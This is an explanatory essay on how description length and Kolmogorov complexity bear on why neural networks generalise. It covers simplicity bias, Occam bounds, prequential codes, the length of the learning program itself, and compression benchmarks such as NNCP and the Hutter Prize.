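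There are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to label 100 pictures as even or odd. The same few dozen made up 90% of the probability under both gradient descent and random sampling. The 913 labellings that both methods produced accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling. Only about one labelling in 10^25 has three errors or fewer, which gives some idea of how strong the shared preference is.

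The agreement is a little less remarkable than it looks from these numbers. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different pictures were nearly independent, so one can estimate the probability of a whole labelling from 100 separate error rates, one per picture. The two methods therefore agree mainly about which pictures are hard. That is still informative, because an optimiser with a strong bias of its own could have had high error rates on different pictures.

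The match held roughly for several optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews. However, a mathematical idealisation of gradient descent, with infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, never produced some labellings that together accounted for about a third of the probability under ordinary training. All the tasks had two classes. The test sets had at most 100 examples, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

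These results come from actual training runs, but on fairly small networks. They suggest that the architecture and initial weights explain why such networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments. But in the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues write that much of the progress in much larger models such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that the optimiser adds.

### From weight space to programs

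So far, "simple" has meant that a function takes up a large share of weight space or that a Lempel–Ziv method compresses its outputs well. Neither is the same as having a short program. For example, a pseudorandom string of outputs has a short program, but Lempel–Ziv methods cannot compress it.

Bushnaq states the bound for neural networks entirely in terms of weight space. The description length C(w\*, ε) of a reference network w\* is −log₂ of the share of weight space whose networks match the log probabilities of w\* to within a tolerance ε. A larger tolerance makes C smaller but adds ε bits to the bound for every label, or 60 bits for 60,000 labels at ε = 0.001.

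Bushnaq offers two conjectures that would connect this quantity to programs. The first is that a mixture of programs with limited time and memory predicts as well as any network, to within C(w\*, ε) plus the bits describing the architecture and small terms for precision. The second is the reverse, that the average over networks predicts as well as any such program, to within the program's length plus a fixed number of bits for expressing a general-purpose computer in the network's weights. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than changing the programming language.

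An MDL explanation of why networks learn needs the second conjecture, because it would guarantee that a rule with a short program is easy for a network. Bushnaq thinks that something like the first conjecture is true and that the second is generally false. The proof's definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials, and there is no reason to expect random polynomials to behave like random programs. The second conjecture might still hold for architectures that can imitate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers (used in most language models) that write out intermediate steps. But Bushnaq's attempts to prove it kept multiplying the program's length by a factor above one, because it is hard to stop unused weights from interfering with the computation. Both conjectures are about an ideal Bayesian learner, so proving them would not show what gradient descent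 does.

### Measuring complexity in trained language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of volume to trained networks. The volume is that of the weight settings near the final weights whose loss is within ε of theirs. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient.

If each of a network's d weights affects the predictions in its own way, λ is d/2. If some weights can change without affecting the predictions, λ is smaller. With two weights, λ is 1 when both matter and 1/2 when one is redundant. It can be smaller still when the set of good solutions has a more complicated shape.

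Urdshals and colleagues proved that some two-part code exceeds the codelength under the true source by about

λ log n

for n examples, provided the model class contains the true source. The classical formula has d/2 where this one has λ. Networks have a great deal of redundancy, so the replacement helps explain why the number of weights exaggerates their complexity so badly.

They then took saved copies of the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, from different points in training. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, and compared that level of rounding with an estimate of λ. The relation was almost linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). The estimates of λ are sensitive to the settings of the estimation method, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers, so the agreement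 mainly shows that two rough measures of complexity capture something similar.

The estimated λ rose during training, and the models became harder to compress. This is compatible with a preference for simple functions, since a learner with that preference should still add complexity when the data justify it. But the same rise would appear in a learner that simply stored more and more about its data, so the result doesn't show that training favours low complexity.

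### The shortest network and the smallest weights

Other results describe what would happen if training found the best possible solution. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) considers labels generated by a short program in a simple language with variables, loops, additions and comparisons. It shows how to turn any such program into a network. The network can be huge, but it consists largely of repeated parts. The paper's coding scheme describes a repeated part once, along with the number of repetitions, so the network's description is short whenever the program is.

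Their theorem concerns the network with the shortest description among all those that fit the data. One of their examples is a program that tests whether a number is prime by multiplying pairs of smaller numbers and checking whether any product equals it. Draw n numbers at random between 1 and N and label each as prime or not. The shortest network that fits these labels then errs on a new number with probability of order

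ln N / n

For N equal to a billion, ln N is about 21. Roughly one number in 21 below a billion is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would be right 95% of the time. The shortest network needs many more than (ln N)², or about 430, examples to do clearly better. That is very few for learning to recognise primes up to a billion, and the network doesn't need to be given any information about multiplication.

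The argument relies on counting short descriptions, much like the Occam bound. It gives no procedure for finding the shortest network and no reason to think gradient descent would find one that tests for primes.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, comes closer to ordinary practice, because the quantity to minimise is one that engineers already penalise. Weight decay keeps the norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size, small. Musat studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest possible sum of squared weights is approximately

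δ² × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

when K(f) is large.

The proof goes in both directions. Each non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the sum, so a small sum means few non-zero weights. Listing k such weights takes about k log₂ k bits, mostly to specify their positions, so a network with a small norm has a short description. Conversely, one can store a program of K bits in the pattern of which weights are zero. Each non-zero weight then encodes about log₂ K bits of the program, so a program of a million bits needs roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

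It follows that the best possible solution under the right amount of weight decay would compress the data almost as well as the best two-part code. The right amount depends on the complexity of the task, and the result holds only in the limit of very complex tasks. Musat also stresses that the result concerns the best solution, not the path of training. No algorithm could find that solution every time, because the minimum norm tracks Kolmogorov complexity so closely that computing it would let us prove ever-larger lower bounds on the complexity of strings, which is known to be impossible.

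The result doesn't support the volume argument either. Musat found that when the weights of ever larger networks of this kind are drawn independently at random, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output. So the smallest network for a function can match its shortest program even if random weights don't favour short programs.

### Small norms are not short programs

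Some people doubt that description length is the right notion of simplicity for gradient descent. A participant in the online discussion *we will select for “explicit search processes with simple objectives”* argued that large networks generalise because gradient descent finds functions with "low function norm, not low description length". Roughly, a function has a low norm if its output changes gradually as its input changes.

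A function can have a low norm without having a short description, and vice versa. A gentle curve through a thousand arbitrary heights has a low norm, but describing it means listing the heights. The parity function, by contrast, takes n bits and returns whether an odd number of k relevant bits are ones. Flipping any relevant bit flips the answer, so the function changes as abruptly as possible, yet a program for it only has to specify which k bits matter. With 10 relevant bits out of 100, that takes about 44 bits. By the Occam bound, a learner that found the shortest rule would need only about 3,400 examples to get the error below 1%.

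*Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes parity as a long-standing hard case for gradient-based learning. A theorem shows that algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, as gradient descent more or less does, need exponentially many averages to learn a parity in the worst case. When the inputs are uniformly random, knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, so training has no partial success to build on. Networks can learn parities under some other input distributions, so the difficulty depends on the distribution as well as the function.

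Parity is a serious problem for the argument that functions with short programs occupy a large share of weight space and that gradient descent therefore tends to find them. At least one of these two steps must fail. If parity occupies a small share of weight space, volume doesn't track program length. If it occupies a large share, gradient descent doesn't track volume.

The claim about norms is also disputed. *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) notes that researchers once conjectured that gradient descent implicitly minimises a norm, but that later theoretical and empirical work gave strong evidence against this. Musat's theorem also weakens the contrast, since in looped transformers the smallest weight norm follows program length. But the theorem is about the size of the weights, not the smoothness of the function, and it assumes that every weight has the same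 fixed precision.

A small weight can hold a lot of information if it is specified precisely. The weight 0.73184 takes more digits to write down than the weight 2, but it adds only about 0.54 to the sum of squares, while 2 adds 4. A penalty on the sum of squares is therefore smaller for 0.73184, whereas a penalty on description length would be smaller for 2.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports experiments that further trained networks that already solved their tasks exactly. With either of the two standard penalties on weight size, or with no penalty, training moved the networks away from the exact solution and made them worse. Minimising the combined description length of the network and the data kept the exact solutions or found shorter ones.

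This is the most direct evidence against the idea that ordinary training favours short descriptions, because the networks started with one and training moved them away from it. The result makes sense even with no penalty. An exact solution gives the true probabilities, but the frequencies in any finite sample differ slightly from them, so moving away from the solution can still lower the training loss. The experiments covered both gradient descent and genetic search, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the better ones. However, they tested whether networks keep an exact solution. A network that drifts from an exact rule to a good approximation may still predict most new cases well, and its function may still be much simpler than most of those that fit the training data.

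### When more data make a complex rule worthwhile

If training does behave like a search for short descriptions, it should move to more complex rules as the data grow. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* turns this into a prediction with numbers. Suppose two rules take L₁ and L₂ bits to describe, and that they need d₁ and d₂ bits per label to correct their predictions. The second rule is longer but more accurate. The two total lengths are equal when the number of labels is

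N = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂)

If one rule takes 200 bits and its corrections take 0.25 bits per label, while the other takes 1,200 bits and its corrections take 0.05 bits per label, the switch should come at 5,000 labels.

The test used altered MNIST pictures, and the task was to tell whether a digit was small or large. The digit's shape determined the answer, up to some noise. Its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. In some versions, each picture also had a watermark, a pattern of dots along one edge that showed which of several sources the picture came from. The watermark helped to predict the label, but using it required memorising a bank of patterns.

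To find out which clue a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled one clue at a time among the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. With few examples, networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In the versions with watermarks, they relied on shape at first and switched to the watermark once there were enough examples to make memorising the patterns worthwhile. Adding patterns to the bank delayed this switch, as the formula predicts. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. The change was gradual in real networks, while the formula assumes that each rule uses one clue and ignores the others.

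More data can therefore make a network less reliable. Between the two switches, the network uses the digit's shape, which would still work on pictures from a new source. After the second switch, it depends on watermarks that those pictures might not have.

These were ordinary trained networks, so the result concerns actual training. But the description lengths L₁ and L₂ are the regrets of networks trained on data in which only one clue was informative, so a clue counts as simple if a network learns it quickly from such data. The experiment therefore shows that how fast networks learn each clue separately predicts which one they will use when several are present. This finding is useful and wasn't guaranteed, but it isn't evidence that the preferred rules have short programs.

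The same work points out that the measure also depends on the learner. For a network designed to ignore colour, the digit's shape would be simpler than its colour, and the network would never make the first switch.

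## What the length of the learner contributes

A network designed to ignore colour has a shorter prequential code only because an engineer built some knowledge of the task into it. A fair comparison between learners therefore has to include the length of each learner's program.

### The full sum

Suppose the receiver has the pictures and a general-purpose computer, but no learner. The sender transmits a program for the learner, then its settings and random seed, and finally the prequential message. A short fixed routine runs the learner, decodes the next block of labels, retrains and repeats. Together these parts make up a program that prints the labels, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program:

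K(labels | pictures) ≤ K(A) + s + L + c

As before, K(A) is the learner's length and L is the prequential codelength. The settings and seed take s bits, and the fixed routine takes c bits. From here on, K(A) includes s unless s is written as a separate term.

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* gives the same inequality without separate terms for the seed and the routine. It adds that K(A) is approximately zero if the learner is a short program like stochastic gradient descent. This can only mean that K(A) is small compared with some other quantity, and whether that is true depends on the quantity. On CIFAR-10, the prequential code of Blier and Ollivier saves 120.8 kbits compared with the uniform code, so the labels still compress if the learner is shorter than that, about 15 kilobytes. On MNIST the saving is 195 kbits. A program several times longer than the 4.10-kbit message would reduce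 that saving only slightly, but it would make up most of the combined length of program and message, so K(A) would not be approximately zero compared with the message.

The learner's length enters the argument about generalisation in four ways, which are easy to confuse. It adds a fixed number of bits to the message, and it is the penalty for choosing a learner with knowledge of the labels. It also bounds how much worse Solomonoff's universal mixture can do than the learner, and it is one term in an upper bound on the complexity of the trained weights.

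### A one-off cost

The learner's program takes the same number of bits however many labels follow, but the number of bits it saves grows with every label. Suppose Laplace's rule takes 200 bits to write as a program, and a coin lands heads on exactly 90% of its tosses.

| Tosses | Message under Laplace's rule (bits) | Message plus program (bits) | Uniform code (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 207 | 10 |
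| 100 | 51 | 251 | 100 |
| 400 | 192 | 392 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 474 | 674 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,697 | 4,897 | 10,000 |

The program pays for itself just short of 400 tosses. If d is the number of bits per toss that the best coin in hindsight saves over the uniform code, and R is the regret, the break-even point is

n = (K(A) + R) / d

For this coin d is 0.531, so 200 / d is 377 tosses. The regret is about 5 bits by then, which adds nine tosses, for a total of 386.

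The weaker the pattern, the more data it takes for the program to save as many bits as its own length. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, the program saves only 0.007 bits per toss, so it takes nearly 29,000 tosses to offset the same 200 bits. With a fair coin, the program never offsets its length because there is no pattern to compress.

On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's network needs about 5,000 pictures before its message is shorter than the uniform code's. Over the remaining 45,000, it saves about 2.7 bits per label on average. At that rate, a 10,000-bit learner would need roughly another 3,700 pictures to offset its own length, and probably somewhat more, because the network saves less per label at first.

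A learner that works on many datasets makes up for its own length sooner, because the sender transmits it only once. A hundred tosses of the 90% coin save 49 bits, far less than the 200 needed to send the learner. Five such coins, tossed a hundred times each, save 247 bits in total, even if some favour heads and others tails, because Laplace's rule treats the two sides alike.

### The price of choosing afterwards

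Researchers usually choose a learner after trying several on the same data. The one they report may have done well partly by luck, and its length limits how much of that success could be due to luck.

To see how, give each learner a weight of 2^(−K(A)). By the Kraft inequality, these weights add up to at most one. Now suppose the labels are random. A single learner, fixed in advance, beats the uniform code by b bits or more with probability at most 2^(−b), by the no-hypercompression inequality. Set b to K(A) + c, where c is now any number of bits we like. The probability for that learner is then at most

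2^(−K(A)) × 2^(−c)

Adding this up over all learners, the chance that any of them beats the uniform code on random labels by c bits more than its own length is at most 2^(−c). Since this bound covers every learner at once, it holds however the learner was chosen, even if someone looked at the labels first. Only the language for writing learners has to be fixed before anyone sees the labels.

For example, suppose someone tries 1,000 learners on random labels and reports that the best one saved 15 bits. Naming one learner out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which leaves a surplus of 5. The chance of a result that good is about 3%, so it's weak evidence of a pattern. If Blier and Ollivier's learner takes 20,000 bits to describe, its surplus on CIFAR-10 is about 100,000 bits, which is far too large to be luck. The calculation also accounts for the fact that the network came from a blog post whose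 author had already worked with the CIFAR-10 labels. Anything the author put into the learner as a result is part of its program, so K(A) counts it.

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) use the same reasoning to ask whether years of reuse have made the standard test sets unreliable. Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, and researchers base new training recipes on old ones that did well on the same test pictures. If they design each recipe after seeing the scores of the earlier ones, then after t attempts on N test pictures the measured error can be off by about √(t/N) in the worst case, a bound that guarantees nothing once t reaches N.

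Counting bits gives a much better guarantee. There are only about 2^k recipes of k bits, so the measured error of a k-bit recipe is very probably off by no more than a small multiple of √(k/N), however many other recipes people tried. The description must make sense to an expert who knows nothing discovered since the test set was created. Otherwise a single name could stand for a technique that became popular because it worked on those pictures. Arora and Zhang put the recipe for ResNet-152, a well-known image network, at between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they count. The network's five best guesses leave out the right label on 4.49% of 50,000 pictures. Their upper bound on its true error is between 7.39% and 9.49%, so reuse of the test set cannot account for most of its success.

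The argument also works without a separate test set. Suppose the examples are independent draws, and count how often the learner's best guess is wrong on labels it has not yet trained on. Each guess is wrong with a probability equal to the true error of the network that made it. For one learner fixed in advance, the chance that the observed share of errors over n labels is more than t below the average true error of these networks is at most e^(−2nt²). Allow each learner a failure probability of δ × 2^(−K(A)) and add up as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every learner then satisfies

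average true error ≤ observed share of errors + √((K(A) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is the Occam bound for a rule that makes some training errors, but it uses the learner's length instead of the rule's, and errors on labels not yet seen instead of training errors. The length of the trained weights doesn't appear. With 50,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 8.3 percentage points for a learner of 1,000 bits and 26.3 points for one of 10,000 bits. The bound applies to the average error of all the networks trained along the way, so it extends to the final network only if more data does not make the learner worse.

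### A limit for the universal mixture

A learner is one of the computable predictors that the universal mixture averages. The learner takes the labels so far and the next picture, and returns probabilities for the next label. Bushnaq's programs take only the current input, but the proof doesn't change if they also take the earlier labels, and the mixture then includes learners.

As in Bushnaq's proof, the mixture gives the labels at least a component's weight times that component's probability, which *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states as a general property of mixtures. A learner with codelength L gives the labels a probability of 2^(−L), and its weight is about 2^(−K(A)). Taking logarithms,

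codelength of the mixture ≤ L + K(A)

up to a small constant. This holds for every sequence of labels, and it doesn't assume that the examples are independent.

The earlier bound on the mixture used the complexity of the source that generates the data. A bound that uses the learner's length can be tighter. Consider a coin whose chance of heads is a number with endless patternless digits. No program can compute that number, so the bound based on the source's complexity is infinite. But Laplace's rule estimates the bias from the tosses, so its program can be short, and the universal mixture uses at most about 200 bits more than the rule does. Over 10,000 tosses with 90% heads, Laplace's rule uses about 7 bits more than the best coin in hindsight, so the mixture's total excess is at most about 207 bits, or 0.02 per toss.

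*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that the universal mixture predicts well whenever some computable predictor has a total excess loss that grows more slowly than the number of observations, even if the source is not computable. However, a limit on total loss can be a very loose limit on later losses. In one of the paper's examples, the limit allows the mixture up to a million errors, but the mixture makes only a small fixed number after the first observation, because that observation supplies almost all the information in the source's program.

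All of this concerns the mixture, which nobody can run. If a network with a short learner encodes the CIFAR-10 labels in 45.3 kbits, the mixture would need at most a little more, but this does not explain why the network did so well. A short learner that predicts badly also gives a valid upper limit for the mixture, but one too high to be useful.

### The complexity of the trained weights

Applying a function to some data cannot add much Kolmogorov complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the rule as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Training is a function of the data and the seed, so

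K(weights) ≤ K(A) + K(data) + s + c

The reason is simply that one way to describe the weights is to describe the data and the learner, and run the training again.

The limit is small when the data also have a short description. An example from the same paper is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level without using any human games. It used only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are simple to describe, so its large files of weights must have low Kolmogorov complexity. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt the measure, because it seems absurd to conclude that AlphaZero learned next to nothing.

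The limit is much weaker for image networks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values of 8 bits each, so the 50,000 training pictures take about 1,229 million bits in raw form. The weights of the 13-million-weight network, at 32 bits each, take 428 million. Describing the weights through the raw training data therefore takes more bits than writing them out directly.

A receiver who already has the pictures can do much better. If the network fits every training label, its complexity given the pictures lies within a narrow range:

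K(labels | pictures) − c′ ≤ K(weights | pictures) ≤ K(labels | pictures) + K(A) + s + c

The upper limit holds because the receiver can reproduce the weights by rerunning the training. The lower limit holds because the receiver can recover the labels by running the trained network on the pictures, using a program of c′ bits. If the learner and c′ are both small, the trained weights are about as complex as the labels, however many weights there are.

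### From a short program to a simple network

A short learner adds little complexity of its own, but the network it trains takes on whatever complexity is in the labels, as the range above shows. With random CIFAR-10 labels, for example, a learner of the same length produces a network that almost certainly takes at least about 166 kbits to describe. So we can't conclude that a trained network is simple, and therefore generalises, just because gradient descent is a short program.

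One can prove an upper limit on the complexity of a particular network trained on real labels by finding a short program that outputs its weights. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a given formal system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain value, often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody can prove that the weights of a given network are very complex, and the lack of such a proof is not evidence that they are simple.

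The second step also fails. An untrained network with weights from a random-number generator has a very short description, consisting of the architecture, the generator and a seed. The Occam bound correctly implies that the network's error on new pictures is close to its error on the training pictures, but with ten classes both are about 90%. A short description keeps the generalisation gap small, but a model also has to fit the data to predict well.

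A network that fits the data and has a short description given the training pictures may still predict badly. The Occam bound does not cover it, because the bound requires a code fixed in advance, and this code depends on the training pictures.

### A rote learner and a learner that contains the labels

A rote learner stores every training picture with its label. For a stored picture it returns the stored label, and for any other picture it gives all ten labels equal probability. The program is a few lines long. If the labels follow a short rule, the trained table also has a short description given the pictures, since applying the rule to them reproduces the stored labels. This short learner therefore produces a model that fits all its training data and is simple given the pictures, yet gets 10% of new pictures right.

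This is consistent with the Occam bound, which implies that a model that fits 50,000 training pictures but mislabels 90% of new ones almost certainly takes at least about 166,000 bits in any code fixed beforehand. The rote learner's table needs those bits to identify its stored pictures.

The full sum also correctly shows no compression. Every new label takes 3.32 bits, so the prequential message is as long as the uniform code, and adding the learner makes the total longer. Regret is misleading here because it includes all 166 kbits of memorised labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a measure that subtracts the loss on test data instead of the training loss. This measure is zero for the rote learner, as it is on average for any well-behaved learner trained on random labels.

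The opposite case is a learner whose program contains a list of the 50,000 training labels, in order. It predicts each label with certainty before receiving it, so its prequential codelength and regret are both zero. It guesses the labels of new pictures. It is the machine-learning version of Grünwald's example of a code that is chosen after seeing the data and writes all of it as "1".

The reasoning that links a short prequential code to low test loss fails for this learner. It requires the next training label to be as new to the learner as a test label would be, which is false if the program already contains that label. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* notes in a footnote that a learning algorithm can contain arbitrary prior knowledge about the task. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* warns that choosing the learner with the shortest prequential code compresses the data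 only if K(A) is low, which is not the case for a learner overfitted to a single dataset.

Measures of how much the weights depend on the training data also fail to detect the problem. Yang and colleagues discuss one such measure, for the part of a network that turns inputs into internal representations, and note that it is zero if the algorithm returns the same result for every training sample. A learner that ignores its training data and returns a network that already contains the answers would therefore get a perfect score.

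| Learner, on CIFAR-10 | Learner's length | Prequential codelength | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote learner | a few lines of code | 166 kbits | 10% |
| Learner containing a list of the labels | at least 166 kbits | 0 | 10% |
| Blier and Ollivier's network | not counted | 45.3 kbits | 93.3% |

Once the program's length is counted, moving a label from the message into the program's list shortens the message by 3.32 bits and lengthens the program by the same amount, so the total does not fall. The bound on average true error handles both artificial learners correctly. The rote learner's observed error rate is already 90%. The learner with the list has an observed error rate of zero, but its penalty is 107 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

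In an intermediate case, a program might contain thousands of finished rules and use the first few labels only to choose among them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out that a single label can determine which rule applies, and so remove far more uncertainty than the one or few bits it takes to send. Such a learner may predict new cases very well if one of its rules is right. Its prequential message would be short, but most of the information about the task would be in K(A).

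A learner can therefore be short and useless, like the rote learner, or extremely long and predict well. Suppose an engineer sets the initial weights of the 13-million-weight network by tossing coins instead of running a generator from a seed. The learner's description grows by up to 428 million bits, but there is no reason to expect worse predictions, so the brevity of gradient descent does not explain why it works.

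The coin tosses also show that the number of bits a receiver needs can differ from the number that should be deducted for choices made after seeing the labels. A receiver who lacks the initial weights needs all 428 million bits to decode the message. But if the engineer tossed the coins without regard to the labels and kept the first result, the tosses could not have depended on the labels. The code was then fixed in advance as far as the tosses are concerned, so any compression it achieves is evidence of a pattern, with no deduction for the tosses. A deduction is needed only for choices that could have depended on the labels.

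For those choices, a short description is a safeguard. A learner of 1,000 bits can contain only a tiny part of the information in 50,000 irregular labels. If it still predicts most of them before training on them, it must have found a regularity connecting the later labels to the earlier ones.

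## How many bits a training procedure takes

To measure a learner's length, one has to describe the training run in enough detail that a receiver who follows the instructions gets exactly the same weights. As an example of how much detail this takes, the code that Blier and Ollivier published with their paper specifies the following for their best CIFAR-10 network.

| Part of the learner | What the script specifies |
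|---|---|
| Preparing the pictures | Conversion of the colours with nine constants, then rescaling |
| Architecture | 13 convolutional layers with 64 to 512 filters, then a layer of 512 units, with dropout |
| Initial weights | Nothing (the library has a default rule) |
| Optimiser | Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 32 pictures |
| Learning-rate schedule | None |
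| Order of the examples | Nothing (the library shuffles them) |
| Augmentation | Random shifts of up to a fifth of the picture, and mirror images |
| Stopping rule | Stop once the training loss has not improved by 0.005 for 500 passes through the data (50 passes with over 10,000 pictures) |
| Retraining | After 10, 20, 40, … labels |
| Random seed | Nothing |

The numbers in the right-hand column are short, and even 20 settings of 10 bits each would take only 200 bits. But every number has to be right. The paper gives the learning rate as 0.001, whereas the script uses 0.0001, and a receiver who trained with the wrong one could not decode anything after the first block.

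The missing seed would cause the same failure, because each run of the script starts from different weights. Adding one takes one more line of code and a number of perhaps 32 bits. Without a seed, the sender would have to transmit every random choice. Specifying an arbitrary order for 50,000 pictures takes about 708 kbits, more than four times the uniform code for their labels. Training uses a new order in every pass.

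The MNIST script decides when to stop training by checking the loss on the next block of labels, which the receiver doesn't have yet, so the sender would have to transmit the number of passes for each of the 13 training runs. The script allows at most 10 million passes, so each number takes no more than 24 bits, and all 13 take no more than 312. If the published figure of 4,100 bits comes from this script, the true message is up to 8% longer.

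### The budget for image labels

Both scripts are short because they call Keras, a library of neural-network components. One line adds a convolutional layer, and another selects Adam. If the receiver already has Keras, the sender only needs to transmit the script. Each script is roughly 9 or 10 kB. Ordinary file compressors typically shrink Python code to about a third of its size, so a reasonable estimate is 3 kB, or 25 kbits, per script.

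| | MNIST (kbits) | CIFAR-10 (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform code | 199 | 166 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |
| Script, compressed (estimate) | 25 | 25 |
| Prequential code plus script | 29 | 70 |
| Longest learner that would still save bits | 195 | 121 |

On MNIST, the script is about six times as long as the encoded labels. Including it raises the compression ratio that Blier and Ollivier report from 0.02 to about 0.15. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rises from 0.27 to about 0.42. The labels still compress in both cases. Tidier scripts would lower both ratios, since both scripts load plotting software and the CIFAR-10 script defines three networks that this learner does not use.

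If the receiver doesn't have Keras, sending the whole library would make the message hundreds of times longer than the plain list of labels. Keras and the numerical software it runs on take up many megabytes, while the saving on MNIST is only 24 kB.

However, the learner uses only a tiny part of the library, so K(A) can be far smaller. Karpathy's *microgpt*, for example, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains a small language model without outside libraries. It includes the network, the gradient calculation, the Adam optimiser and the training loop. At around 45 characters a line, it would come to 9 kB, or about 3 kB compressed.

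An image classifier would need other parts, such as convolutional layers, augmentation and a decoder for the labels. If these tripled the program's length to about 72 kbits, the totals would be 76 kbits for MNIST and 117 kbits for CIFAR-10, still well below the uniform code. The CIFAR-10 result is less secure, because the saving would disappear if the compressed program were longer than 15 kB. The program would also be impractical to run, since plain Python is extremely slow at training image networks.

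Any such figure is only an upper limit on K(A). *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy's remark that the file had 243 lines until a simpler way of calculating gradients reduced it to 200. The next simplification may be just as hard to foresee.

The length of a self-contained program also includes any information about the labels that would otherwise be hidden in a library. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, dates from 2015, six years after CIFAR-10. If researchers adopted it partly because it worked well on datasets like CIFAR-10, a library that provides it contains some information about the labels, and a program that calls it with a single word uses that information without including it in its length.

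### Text compression, where the program counts

Text compression contests have counted the length of the program in the score for two decades. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how well they compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The score is the size of the compressed text plus the size of a zip archive containing the decompressor.

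The rules in Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* closely match the definition of a learner's length. The archive must include dictionaries, configuration files and any libraries that are not a normal part of the system. If the decompressor needs particular settings, their length counts too. Entrants may tune a program to the benchmark text, even if it then fails on every other file, because anything the program contains about the text adds to its size. But the programming language must be general-purpose and not designed to improve the ranking.

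One of the leading programs, Fabrice Bellard's NNCP, uses a neural network with a prequential code. It trains a transformer on the text while encoding it, and the decompressor repeats the training. The figures below come from Mahoney and from Bellard's paper *NNCP*.

| Program | Compressed text (MB) | Decompressor (MB) | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.59 | 0.04 | 322.63 |
| xz | 197.33 | 0.04 | 197.37 |
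| cmix v21 | 107.96 | 0.28 | 108.24 |
| NNCP v3.2 | 106.63 | 0.63 | 107.26 |

NNCP's decompressor makes up only 0.6% of the total. An earlier release, version 3, had 199 million weights, which would take 796 MB at 32 bits each, more than seven times the size of the whole compressed file. Text is a much clearer case of compression by a neural network than image labels are, because even a generous count of the program's length hardly changes the result. The same program would be far too long for CIFAR-10, since its 629 kB is about 40 times the saving on those labels.

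A longer program can reduce the total description length. Between versions 3.1 and 3.2, NNCP's decompressor grew by 0.43 MB while the compressed text shrank by 1.75 MB. Much of a decompressor may be knowledge of the language. In version 5 of cmix, which combines the predictions of many small models, a compressed word list took up 90,065 of the archive's 163,552 bytes. A language model's token list is likewise part of its learner.

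Even the order of the data can be worth describing. The program starlit rearranges the Wikipedia articles so that similar ones follow each other, which makes the later ones easier to predict. It stores the new order and a dictionary, which together increase the program's length from 124,984 to 401,505 bytes. When cmix adopted the reordering along with other improvements, its total fell by 4.2 MB.

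The benchmark only partly solves the library problem. In March 2026, fifth place went to tensorflow-compress, which also trains a network while decoding. The benchmark counts its decompressor as 55,283 bytes, which cannot include TensorFlow, a library of hundreds of megabytes. Adding just 50 MB for the library would drop the program to about thirtieth place. Read strictly, the rules seem to require counting the library, but TensorFlow is a general tool that nobody wrote for this contest.

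The Hutter Prize pays for better compression of the same text. It also counts program size, since under its rules the score is the size of the compressor plus that of a self-extracting archive. The prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the latest record as 110,793,128 bytes, from September 2024. Entrants are limited to 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours of computation, which rules out NNCP's approach of training a large network on a graphics processor.

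The best scores have since improved. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reports a total of 105,388,353 bytes for another transformer that learns while decoding. The total includes 4.33 MB of weights trained beforehand, but not the full network of 163 million weights, which the receiver rebuilds. The program ranked second in September 2026. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November a dozen hybrid programs could beat it, but none of them relied on a neural network alone.

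### Language-model pretraining

Training a language model from scratch can be treated as a much larger version of the same exercise. Wan (2025), in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws*, divides the message into the encoded text, the training code with its seeds, and the number of tokens to decode. The sender encodes the text by arithmetic coding, which starts with the interval from 0 to 1, narrows it in proportion to the model's probability for each successive token, and transmits a number inside the last interval. Wan calls the length of the other two parts negligible.

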